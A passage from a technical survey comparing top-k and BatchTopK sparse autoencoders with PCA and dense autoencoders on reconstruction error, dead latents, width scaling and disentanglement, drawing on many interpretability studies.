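With linear decoders, the VAE uses about three times as many active latents as the top-k model and still has a higher error. With deep decoders, the errors are close: the VAE's is slightly lower on digits, with two more latents, and slightly higher on clothing, with three more. We would expect this if a deep decoder can make up for a fixed set of latents, but images also differ from language-model vectors in other ways. The image models were also narrow. Those for digits had only 32 latents, so selecting the top 16 left little choice. On the language-model vectors, PCA with 88 components might do better than the VAE, whose objective includes more than squared error.

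VAEase has a lower error than top-k with fewer active latents in both linear comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* suggests that this is because a fixed k gives simple and complicated inputs the same number of latents.

Interpretability is a reason to keep the decoder linear even if a deep one would reconstruct better. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that a person should be able to understand each latent separately and add up the explanations. A linear decoder allows this because each latent contributes its own vector, regardless of the other latents' values. In the deep decoder for the star, changing the latent from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the output to a different arm, so the same latent means different things at different values. The number of latents is then a poor measure of how much a person has to understand.

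## When does the advantage shrink, vanish or reverse?

At equal k, the best top-k autoencoder with at least 2k latents never has a higher error than PCA on the training data. On some data it can only match PCA, and a trained model does worse only if training fails to find a good enough solution. Experiments haven't found this so far. A trained top-k or BatchTopK model had a lower error than fixed PCA on all 14 sets of vectors tested by Delisle and Tan and in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. The known reversals are in performance on tasks, such as image–text search with 64 active dimensions, not in reconstruction error.

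### Data that leave little to gain

A top-k model can't gain more than the variance that PCA leaves unexplained. PCA leaves none if all inputs lie in one flat k-dimensional space or if k reaches d, so the two models tie in both cases. The gain can be small well before k reaches d. On the Copernicus-FM embeddings, PCA with 185 components left only 6.9% of the variance unexplained, and BatchTopK reduced this to 4.8%. A large k also makes the sparse model less sparse. In a GPT-2 autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained with 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average latent can be active on up to a quarter of all inputs.

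For a given k, the advantage depends on how many features each input combines. Suppose 768 features have directions at right angles to each other, and every input is the sum of s randomly chosen features with strength 1 or −1. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA with 64 components leaves 92% of it unexplained whatever s is. A top-64 model with one latent for each sign of each feature reconstructs up to 64 of the s features. It leaves nothing unexplained if s is 64, half if s is 128, and 92% if s is 768. A different dictionary might do better in the last case, but this one does no better than PCA.

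Real vectors may combine a few strong features with variation that is spread thinly over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyze a simple model of this kind. They treat the vector for a piece of reasoning text as a cue, such as the word "wait", plus variation from the many ways to phrase and order the same reasoning. The cue has one direction and a fixed strength a. The variation is Gaussian, with an average squared length of b², and is spread evenly over m other directions. The dictionary has one direction for the cue and one for each of the others. If the code keeps the k coordinates furthest from zero, the share of the variation that it retains is on average at most

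(k/m) · (2 ln(2m) + 2)

For k = 64 and m = 4,096, this limit is 31%, but the top-k code actually explains about 12% of the variation. PCA with 64 components would explain 1.6%. The top-k code's advantage is small because both methods leave most of the variation unexplained. Fletcher and colleagues proved a limit for Gaussian data under which even the best dictionary of 16,384 directions would explain at most 25%.

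The cue survives much more easily. With b = 1 and a = 0.1, its squared length is only a hundredth of the variation's, but a typical coordinate of the variation is about 0.016, so the cue is nearly always among the 64 largest coordinates. The code drops it on at most about one input in 100,000, by another of their bounds. The code would therefore preserve the word "wait" but lose most of what distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another.

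This is a mathematical model, and Ma and colleagues didn't measure how much variation trained autoencoders drop. Delisle and Tan's top-k model for Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, left only 25% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so most of the variance in real vectors can't be spread this evenly. The argument may still apply to the unexplained part.

### Features that fill several dimensions

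Some features need more than one direction. The language model Mistral-7B, for example, arranges the months in a ring, which needs at least two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi proved how the number of decoder directions, N, must grow when a feature has more dimensions than the code has active latents:

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d_i − k)/k)

- d_i is the number of dimensions that feature i fills.
- k is the number of directions that one reconstruction can combine, and is smaller than d_i.
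- t is the length of the vectors. The theorem considers inputs that contain only feature i and all have this length.
- ε is the largest distance allowed between any of these inputs and its reconstruction.
- C is a positive constant that depends on d_i, k and the range of directions the feature takes, but not on t or ε.

The theorem assumes that the feature's vectors include every direction within some cone, and that ε is small compared with the width of that cone.

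When d_i = 10 and k = 2, the exponent is (10 − 2)/2 = 4, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 2⁴ = 16, and reducing ε to a tenth multiplies it by 10,000. With k = 1, the exponent is 9, and halving ε multiplies the bound by 512. With k = 5, the exponent is 1, and halving ε only doubles the bound. At k = 10, ten orthogonal directions reconstruct the feature exactly if the latents can take either sign.

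A rough count explains the exponent. N directions can form about N^k flat spaces of dimension k. Each passes within ε of a fraction of the feature's vectors, and this fraction is proportional to (ε/t)^(d_i − k), because a vector must be close to the space in each of the remaining d_i − k dimensions. Covering all the vectors requires N^k times this fraction to be at least some constant. Solving for N gives the formula.

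A dense autoencoder with k latents and a linear decoder can't cover such a feature at all, so the theorem doesn't favor PCA. A top-k model can reduce its error by adding latents, but the number it needs rises steeply as the error falls. Because C is unknown, the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the number of latents that a real feature would need.

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to inputs that also contain noise and other features. There, k is the total number of active latents, so with k = 64 the bound applies only to features of more than 64 dimensions. In practice, several features have to share the 64 latents, and eight features with 16 dimensions each would need 128 for an exact reconstruction.

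Dalili and Mahdavi showed the effect of sharing in an experiment on artificial vectors with known features. They counted how many of a top-k model's latents accounted for 90% of its contribution to each feature. With 64 active latents, each 16-dimensional feature took about 32 latents, or two per dimension, the number needed to have one for each sign. With 32 active latents, the count rose to 647 and the reconstruction got worse. Four-dimensional features took about 8 latents each in both cases.

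Covering a feature with many latents also takes more training data, because each latent learns only from the inputs that activate it. For 1,000 directions and k = 1, Dalili and Mahdavi's bound implies that a 95% chance of using every direction at least once requires at least 9,800 inputs with the feature.

### Dead latents

A latent outside the k largest adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the squared error provides no gradient for its weights. If this happens on every input, the latent is dead and stays dead. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), even a latent with positive raw values can die if it never ranks among the k largest. The paper also identifies outliers in individual input coordinates as a cause.

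Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, which made the error substantially worse. They counted a latent as dead if it hadn't been active in 10 million tokens. One of their remedies is to start training with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to the direction it adds. The other is an auxiliary loss that makes dead latents reconstruct the remaining error:

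total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here e = x − x̂ is the error of the normal reconstruction, and ê is an approximation of e that uses only the dead latents with the largest raw values. Researchers typically use 512 of them and set α to 1/32. The dead latents then receive a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the active latents miss. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents died in the 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4.

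More latents die when k is small, since fewer receive a gradient from each input. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports results for top-k models with 9,216 latents, trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini. Without the auxiliary loss, 4% of latents were dead at k = 256, 14% at k = 128 and 29% at k = 64. With it, 0.4% were dead at k = 64.

The auxiliary loss doesn't always work so well. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), models with small k took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never got 90% of them working. This may be why additional width didn't measurably reduce the sparser models' error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data, found more dead latents in BatchTopK models with about 15 active latents, despite the auxiliary loss. These latents were still active occasionally, and the paper suggests that training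 had settled into a poor local minimum.

The implementation of the auxiliary path also matters. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if this path sets negative values to zero, a latent whose raw values are always negative gets no gradient from it either. Leaving the negative values unchanged made the auxiliary reconstruction 7 to 14 times as large as the error it was supposed to match, so the paper shrinks them instead.

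Dead latents alone would rarely make a top-k model worse than PCA. If 90% of 3,072 latents died, 307 would remain, more than the 128 needed to copy PCA with 64 components. But the remaining latents would have to point in suitable directions, which training doesn't guarantee.

### When additional width stops helping

Adding latents can't raise the lowest attainable error, because the model could simply ignore them. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of autoencoders trained on GPT-4's vectors. With their coefficients, it is approximately

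FVU ≈ 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

The formula holds only when k is much smaller than d. For k = 64, it gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.43 with 32,768 latents, 0.31 with about a million and 0.26 with about 16 million. Only its first term depends on the number of latents, n. Doubling n reduces that term by 11% at k = 32 and by 14% at k = 128, so additional latents help more when more of them can be active.

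The second term is 0.19 at k = 64 and does not change as n grows. In principle, an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything, so 0.19 can't be a true minimum. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of each vector may be unstructured noise, which additional latents would reduce so slowly that the error seems to level off.

Wider models also need more training tokens. On GPT-4's vectors, the number needed for the error to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens. With a fixed amount of data, the wider model may end up worse.

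That may explain a result of Wen and colleagues, who varied the width n from d to 16d for embeddings from two image networks. Nearest-neighbor accuracy on ImageNet rose until n = 4d and then fell, especially at small k. They attribute the decline to latents that the model doesn't fully use. The result is consistent with the formula, since accuracy can fall while reconstruction error decreases. ImageNet also has only 1.3 million training images, whereas Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest model.

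Errors can also rise with width. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports normalized errors of 0.014, 0.059, 0.010 and 0.055 for top-k models for GPT-2 with widths of 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576. The best possible model with 6,144 latents can't be four times worse than the best possible one with 3,072, so the training or the setup must be responsible. A comparison at one width can therefore give a misleading impression of either method.

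Even a successfully trained autoencoder may use additional latents unhelpfully. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model a choice between covering a common multi-dimensional feature more finely and representing a rarer feature for the first time. They assume that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that error on a feature with n_i latents is proportional to n_i^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, common features absorb a growing share of the latents. In one simulation with a single such feature, 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

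The total error still falls in that case, but more slowly, as n^−β. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way. In small experiments with L1 autoencoders, the tiling occurred when all of a feature's vectors had the same length. It largely disappeared when the lengths varied, and varied lengths may be more realistic.

### An encoder that picks the wrong latents

A good dictionary doesn't help if the encoder selects the wrong directions from it. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the encoder rows are the same vectors, and k is 2. For the input (2, 0, 1), the raw values are 2, 1.6 and 1. The model keeps the first two latents, although the first and third would reconstruct the input exactly. The closest the first two can get to the input is (2, 0, 0), which leaves a fifth of its squared length unexplained.

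The second latent has a large value only because its direction overlaps with the first. The greedy method that Jeong and Kim studied would subtract the first direction's contribution and then choose the third, which matches the remainder, (0, 0, 1). A top-k encoder computes all its values at once, so it can't make this correction. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that the usual one-layer encoder corresponds to one step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm that normally runs for many steps.

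In this example, training could fix the problem by changing the encoder rows, because there are only as many directions as dimensions. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that no one-layer encoder can recover every code when there are more directions than dimensions and at least two can be active. They call the difference from the best possible code the amortisation gap. The encoder computes its n raw values linearly from d numbers, so those values vary in at most d dimensions. The correct codes vary in more, which causes the gap.

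The theorem assumes that d is at least k ln(n/k), so that an ideal method could recover the codes, and that the directions don't overlap too much. The usual GPT-2 proportions meet the first condition, since 64 × ln(3,072/64) ≈ 248 is below 768. On artificial data with eight dimensions and 16 sources, three of them active, encoders with a hidden layer predicted the true codes better than one-layer encoders did.

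The theorem shows that the gap is nonzero but doesn't give its size. PCA has no such gap, because a linear encoder finds its best code. An imperfect encoder therefore reduces the measured advantage of top-k models, and a better encoder for the same dictionary could increase it.

Near-ties between latents also mean that a latent active on one text may be inactive on a paraphrase of it. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often active latents stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare latents in GPT-2 autoencoders, the average fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128, and width made little difference. Over the same range of k, the widest model's squared error improved from 1.35 to 0.89.

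The active latents closest to the cutoff were the least stable. About 94% of them became inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Raising k lowers the reconstruction error but also activates more latents that a small change in wording can turn off. Some paraphrases may remove a detail that a rare latent represents, so a latent becoming inactive is not always a mistake.

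### The same k for every input

A fixed k gives simple inputs more latents than they need and complicated inputs too few. Suppose that half of the inputs contain two features and the other half six, all orthogonal and with strength 1. With k = 4, the simple inputs have two unneeded latents, while the complicated ones lose two features. The average squared error is 1, or a quarter of the average squared length. If the simple inputs used two latents and the complicated ones six, the average number of active latents would still be 4, but the error would be zero.

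Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active latents vary between inputs by fixing k only as an average over a batch. After training, they replace the batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold, so that the code for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch. The threshold is the smallest active value in a batch, averaged over many batches. In one model, the number of active latents ranged from one, mostly on the marker that opens each text, to more than 80. BatchTopK generally had a lower error than top-k on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B.

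*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict the right number of latents for each input. During most of training, every latent has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted number, which lets gradients reach the small network. A penalty applies when the average prediction exceeds the target k. In the final phase, the model switches to ordinary top-k selection with the predicted number. The table gives the share of variance explained, with the average number of active latents in brackets.

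| Vectors | Target k | Top-k | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP images | 60 | 86.3% (60) | 86.7% (61.9) | 86.5% (62.6) |
| CLIP images | 140 | 93.3% (140) | 94.3% (152.8) | 93.5% (149.3) |
| CLIP images | 220 | 97.0% (220) | 97.7% (235.2) | 96.8% (223.5) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 82.8% (20) | 83.1% (19.5) | 82.1% (18.0) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 88.2% (80) | 88.2% (75.6) | 87.4% (74.4) |
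| Gemma-2-2B | 320 | 92.7% (320) | 92.8% (302.3) | 92.0% (302.4) |

BatchTopK used more latents than its target on CLIP and fewer on Gemma. When we correct for this by interpolating between the top-k results, BatchTopK still leads by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in each row. SoftSAE does not lead after the same correction, and it took about 6 hours to train on Gemma, compared with 2.5 hours for the other models. Stępień and colleagues say SoftSAE's main contribution is its ability to match the number of active latents to the complexity of each input.

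Wang and colleagues use sparsemax, which subtracts a common threshold from all raw values and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the rest add up to 1, which lets the number of active latents vary. Raw values of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0 (two active latents), while 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 become 1, 0 and 0 (one). On GPT-2, sparsemax had lower errors than top-k at all four widths, for example 0.005 instead of 0.014 at width 3,072. But the results don't include the number of active latents, and the encoder also differs, so the lower errors may not come from letting that number vary.

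In the comparison at nearly equal numbers of active latents, fixing k lowers explained variance by less than half a percentage point. Top-k and PCA differ by much more at small k, by tens of points, although Gemma's dominant direction may hide part of the effect of fixing k.

The table summarizes the conditions for a large advantage over PCA at equal k.

| What a large advantage requires | What happens otherwise | Source |
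|---|---|---|
| Inputs that don't all lie near one k-dimensional flat space | The two models tie, or nearly so | Follows from the PCA bound |
| k well below d | PCA leaves little variance to gain | *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* |
| Variation concentrated in a few directions per input | Both models lose most of the variation | Ma and colleagues (theory) |
| Enough active latents for the dimensions of each feature | The number of directions needed rises steeply as the error falls | Dalili and Mahdavi |
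| Few latents spent on a dominant direction | Less of the budget remains for the rest of the vector | Delisle and Tan |
| Few dead latents | The effective width shrinks and the error rises | Gao and colleagues |
| Enough training for the chosen width | Additional latents stop helping | *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* |
| An encoder that finds a good support | The error stays above the dictionary's minimum | O'Neill and Klindt |
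| A k that suits each input | Complicated inputs lose features, at a small average cost | Bussmann and colleagues; Stępień and colleagues |

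## Are the sparse latents more disentangled than dense ones?

A code is disentangled if its latents correspond one-to-one with features. There is a mathematical reason to expect top-k latents to come closer to this than dense ones. In experiments, sparse latents respond to fewer concepts than dense ones. But so do the latents of sparse autoencoders with random dictionaries, so this alone doesn't show that training has found the right features.

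### Mixing the latents

A dense linear autoencoder can mix its latents and undo the mixing in its decoder without changing the reconstruction error. Its training therefore doesn't favor a solution with a separate latent for each feature over the infinitely many whose latents combine features. A latent that combines n independent features in equal parts has a correlation of 1/√n with each, or 0.58 for three features.

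PCA removes this freedom by making its directions orthogonal and ordering them by variance, but features needn't follow either rule. Suppose two independent features have variance 1 and the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The first principal component lies halfway between these directions and measures the sum of the two features, while the second measures their difference, so neither component measures a single feature on its own.

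Sparsity restricts the mixing. Suppose only one of two features is present at a time, with codes such as (2, 0) and (0, 3). Rotating the latents by 45 degrees turns these into (1.41, 1.41) and (−2.12, 2.12), which a model with k = 1 can't produce because both latents are active. Only reordering the latents or rescaling them separately keeps one latent active in each code. A top-1 model with three latents can reconstruct the three-armed star exactly only if its directions lie along the arms.

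This depends on the data, though. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves the error unchanged, so sparsity doesn't favor one set of directions over another.

### When sparse coding recovers the true features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, state conditions under which sparse coding recovers the true features up to their order and signs:

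1. Each input contains at most K features.
2. Small groups of feature directions are close to orthogonal. If the columns of A are the directions, then (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every sufficiently sparse code z, with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.
3. The method finds the sparse code exactly.

The second condition is called the restricted isometry property. Longon and colleagues state it for codes with K nonzero values, but it has to hold for codes with 2K, because two codes with K nonzero values each can differ in 2K places. With K = 1, for example, their version allows two features to share the same direction, and no method could tell those features apart.

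Real vectors may fail all three conditions. Some of their variation may be spread over many directions instead of K, as in Ma and colleagues' model of reasoning text. O'Neill and Klindt proved that a one-layer encoder generally can't find every code exactly. The second condition is also very strict. Among 128 random directions in 768 dimensions, some combination has nearly twice the squared length it would have if the directions were orthogonal, so δ is about 0.98 for K = 64. Random directions fail the condition once K exceeds about 13. A trained network's directions could satisfy it better than random ones, or worse if related features have similar directions.

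Even when the conditions hold, they guarantee only that the codes are unique for a given set of directions. An autoencoder also has to learn the directions, which is harder.

Recovery can still succeed without the guarantee. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders far outside the theorem's range, on vectors with 100 coordinates built from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had the correct width and number of active latents. When all directions were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions.

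When the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, top-k recovered 43% of the features. BatchTopK and two other kinds of sparse autoencoder recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If features in language models have similarly uneven frequencies, a top-k dictionary could miss most of the rare ones.

Longon and colleagues also compared sparse latents with dense ones. They trained small, narrow autoencoders to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons and rebuild them, then trained top-k autoencoders with 64 latents on the neurons' values. The top-k latents matched the true features better than the neurons did for all three neuron counts.

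Two copies of a network, trained from different random starting weights, mixed the same features in different ways. With 16 or 32 neurons, the top-k latents of the two copies agreed much better than their neurons did. With 8 neurons, the latents agreed less, perhaps because the two copies kept different features.

The true features of a real language model are unknown, but training an autoencoder twice shows whether the data determine its latents. Delisle and Tan found that an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. The dominant direction in these models has many equally sparse decompositions, and different runs find different ones. Bypass, which handles that direction separately, raised the share of the top 50 latents that matched from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Much of the disagreement between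 runs about the most important latents therefore comes from that one direction.

### The shape of the concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each kind of sparse autoencoder can isolate only concepts with a certain geometry. A latent can follow one concept only if the region of inputs that activates it matches the region where examples of the concept lie.

- A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others.
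- A top-k latent is active where its raw value is among the k largest. If the encoder has no constant terms, doubling an input doubles every raw value and leaves their order unchanged. The latent's region is therefore made of wedges that meet at the origin, and concepts have to differ in angle. They also have to need the same number of latents, because k is fixed.

For example, suppose one concept is clustered around (1, 0) and another around (3, 0). The two centers always activate the same top-k latents, so no latent can respond to only one of the concepts.

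Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on clusters in a plane. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a latent is active on most examples of a concept and on few others. The best ReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for a cluster that no straight line could separate. Top-k scored about the same on both clusters, and not especially well on either.

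A second test used five clusters that filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Top-k autoencoders explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so reaching 80% on all five required a k above 126.

They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, whose encoder measures the distance from the input to a set of learned points and then applies sparsemax, so the number of active latents can vary. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters in the plane, and it also had the most concept-specific latents on an image model's vectors. However, all the concepts in these experiments were mutually exclusive. Such data suits a method based on distances to points, and differs from the superposition hypothesis, in which an input combines several features.

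Dense methods also require certain conditions. For example, PCA separates two independent features only if their directions are orthogonal and their variances differ. We should not expect either sparse or dense codes to disentangle every kind of data.

### Concepts in satellite embeddings

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compares sparse and dense codes on mapped concepts such as water and cropland. Benson and colleagues sorted the classes of 14 published maps into 20 groups. They counted a latent as aligned with a group if it separated at least one of the group's classes from other pixels with an AUROC of 0.65 or more. The AUROC is the probability that a random pixel of the class has a higher value than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance. A latent could also qualify by having lower values on the class.

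The median original coordinate of the AlphaEarth embedding aligned with 12 groups, and the median PCA component aligned with 9. Of the 672 working latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder, 80% aligned with no group and 8% with exactly one.

The frozen-decoder baseline did just as well, which weakens this evidence for disentanglement. Its decoder directions were random, yet 89% of its 974 working latents aligned with at most one group. It also had more latents that aligned with at least one group, 234 compared with 136.

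This is mostly because each sparse latent is active on few pixels. A latent that is active on a share p of a class's pixels and on no others has an AUROC of ½ + p/2, so it has to be active on 30% of the class to reach 0.65. With 16 of 1,024 latents active per pixel, the average latent is active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most latents can't align with a large class. A latent that was active on a tenth of all cropland and nowhere else would be perfectly specific to cropland, but it would score 0.55 and count as aligned with no class. The count therefore shows that sparse latents are selective, but not that they match the concepts on the maps.

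Training slightly increased the number of classes with at least one aligned latent. At a threshold of 0.60, there were 140 such classes in the trained model and 129 in the frozen-decoder baseline, in one run each. But the sparse latents, though more selective than the original coordinates, were less accurate at detecting their own groups. Benson and colleagues compared the most specific aligned latent for each group with the most specific aligned coordinate. The latents had an average AUROC of 0.75 for their own group, compared with 0.84 for the coordinates, which were aligned with a median of 8 groups each.

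The leading sparse latents resembled principal components cut into pieces, with each piece active in one region of the world. Such a piece could still be useful if it marked a meaningful subtype. Benson and colleagues examined three latents that were active mainly on woody vegetation. For one, 80% of the patches where it was most active lay in tropical rainforest climates, and for another, 91% lay in subarctic and continental climates. But random compact subdivisions of forest patches matched climate and biome maps about as well, because climate varies smoothly across the globe, so it is unclear whether the latents separate kinds of vegetation or just regions.

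### A property that PCA merges

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that processes data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with 1,024 latents, 16 of them active on average, on the network's 256-coordinate vectors. Nearly all of the light pulses in "clean" events were fully recorded, but most of those in "auxiliary-dominated" events weren't, which makes auxiliary-dominated events more prone to noise. PCA's tenth component combined the clean and auxiliary-dominated properties, while the sparse autoencoder had separate latents for them.

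The codes do differ here, but the sparse one may not be disentangling two features. An event with few auxiliary pulses is clean by definition, so the two properties are opposite ends of one scale. A top-k model that copied PCA would also use two latents for this scale, one for each sign.

Neither half of the definition of disentanglement holds fully in this model. The latent for clean events also distinguished bright events from dim ones, with an AUROC of 0.82. The scale from clean to auxiliary was spread over many latents, with average activity falling steadily along it in 194 latents and rising in 135 others. Most of the 1,024 latents matched none of the tested concepts. The latent for auxiliary activity passed the validation tests in only one of four training runs, while the main latent for clean events passed in three.

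Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on all 256 coordinates. One classifier predicted the network's error in estimating a particle's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, so the vector contained information about that error, but no single sparse latent passed their tests for it.

### Images with known factors

Researchers who study variational autoencoders have long measured disentanglement on artificial images whose factors they control, such as the hues of the object, wall and floor in the 3DShapes dataset. A common score, DCI, is highest when each latent depends on one factor. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a standard VAE scored 0.669 on 3DShapes, and a β-VAE, which penalizes the information in its latents more strongly, scored 0.805.

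Dense codes can also do well without such a penalty. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) trained plain dense autoencoders and then applied independent component analysis to their latents. This combination usually outperformed specialized disentanglement models. So although dense autoencoders are free to mix latents, a second step can separate the factors without any sparsity if the factors are independent.

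No study appears to have given a top-k autoencoder and a VAE the same disentanglement test on such images. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* compares the two on data with a known structure, but it counts active latents instead of checking what each one represents. There is some indirect evidence about sparsity in general:

- *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) trained a VAE to have sparse codes for pictures of clothing. Trousers, dresses and shirts then used largely different latents, usually without a worse reconstruction. The paper also found that disentanglement scores varied greatly, apparently by chance, so small differences between methods may mean little.
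- *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) tested two kinds of sparsity on artificial images of cars and other objects. Making the latents themselves sparse often gave lower disentanglement scores than making the dependencies between latents and outputs sparse.

These images are also a poor match for top-k models, because every factor is present in every image. A wall always has a hue, so a latent for hue would always be active. A top-k model would more naturally use separate latents for red walls and blue walls, and a score that rewards having one latent per factor would penalize this.

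*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) similarly found that, in simulated data with known hidden variables, the number of top-k latents per variable grew roughly exponentially with the width, whatever the value of k. A wider top-k model may therefore do worse on the second half of the definition, which requires a single latent for each feature.

### Random dictionaries in language models

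An early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), compared the latents of L1 autoencoders trained on language model activations with PCA components and other baselines. A language model read texts on which a latent was active, wrote a description of the latent, and used that description to predict the latent's activity on other text. These predictions were more accurate for the sparse latents than for the baselines.

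The paper also checked two ways the comparison could be unfair, and neither explained the advantage. One was scoring latents on the texts that activated them most strongly. The other was that a sparse latent can respond to only part of a direction, much like the separate clean and auxiliary latents in the neutrino model.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores of this kind require a learned dictionary. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

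- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. The second column is the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, from a single latent chosen for that concept. Guessing would give 0.50. The last column measures whether replacing some latents can change one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

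| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy of one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A language model also described the latents of the soft-frozen version (0.88) almost as well as those of the trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues found that the restricted versions of ordinary top-k autoencoders were similarly competitive with the trained ones, even though top-k had succeeded on their artificial data.

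The paper's headline comparison makes the random versions look stronger than any one of them is, because it takes scores from different versions. It compares the trained model's accuracy of 0.72 with the frozen decoder's 0.69, but compares the trained model's editing score of 0.72 with the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73. The frozen decoder is much worse at editing and reconstruction.

The soft-frozen decoder also leaves room for a lot of learning, so its directions aren't necessarily random. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly orthogonal to any given feature, so a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any feature. A tighter limit of 0.95 would still allow a similarity of about 0.3, and the editing score with that limit was 0.681.

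Even so, the model with the strictly frozen decoder keeps most of the accuracy with a single latent. One reason is that its encoder is trained, so training can still change when each latent is active. Another is that it has 73,728 latents to choose from, and some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The same effect would favor a top-k model over a dense autoencoder with the same k, because the best of several thousand latents tends to match a concept more closely by chance than the best of 64.

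These controls show that a high interpretability score doesn't prove that a dictionary contains the network's features. They don't show that dense latents are equally interpretable, because every control is itself a sparse autoencoder. Even if sparse latents are easier to describe than PCA components mainly because they are rarely active, that is still an advantage for someone who has to interpret them.

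### Random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained top-k autoencoders with k = 32 on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, latents from the trained and random versions had similar interpretability scores. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the scores fell nearly to chance.

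However, most latents in the random models responded to a single token or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests that they represented more abstract properties. The interpretability score doesn't measure how abstract a latent is, so a latent that is active only on the word "the" can score well because it is very easy to describe.

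This may be because text is already sparse, since any one word is absent from most positions, and random layers largely preserve this sparsity. The latents of a random model may then be well disentangled, but they reflect properties of the input text rather than anything the model has learned. However, Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random versions of small models, and Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained from random one-layer models by their scores. In chess, where useful concepts needn't be rare, other researchers found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

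## Does better reconstruction bring better features?

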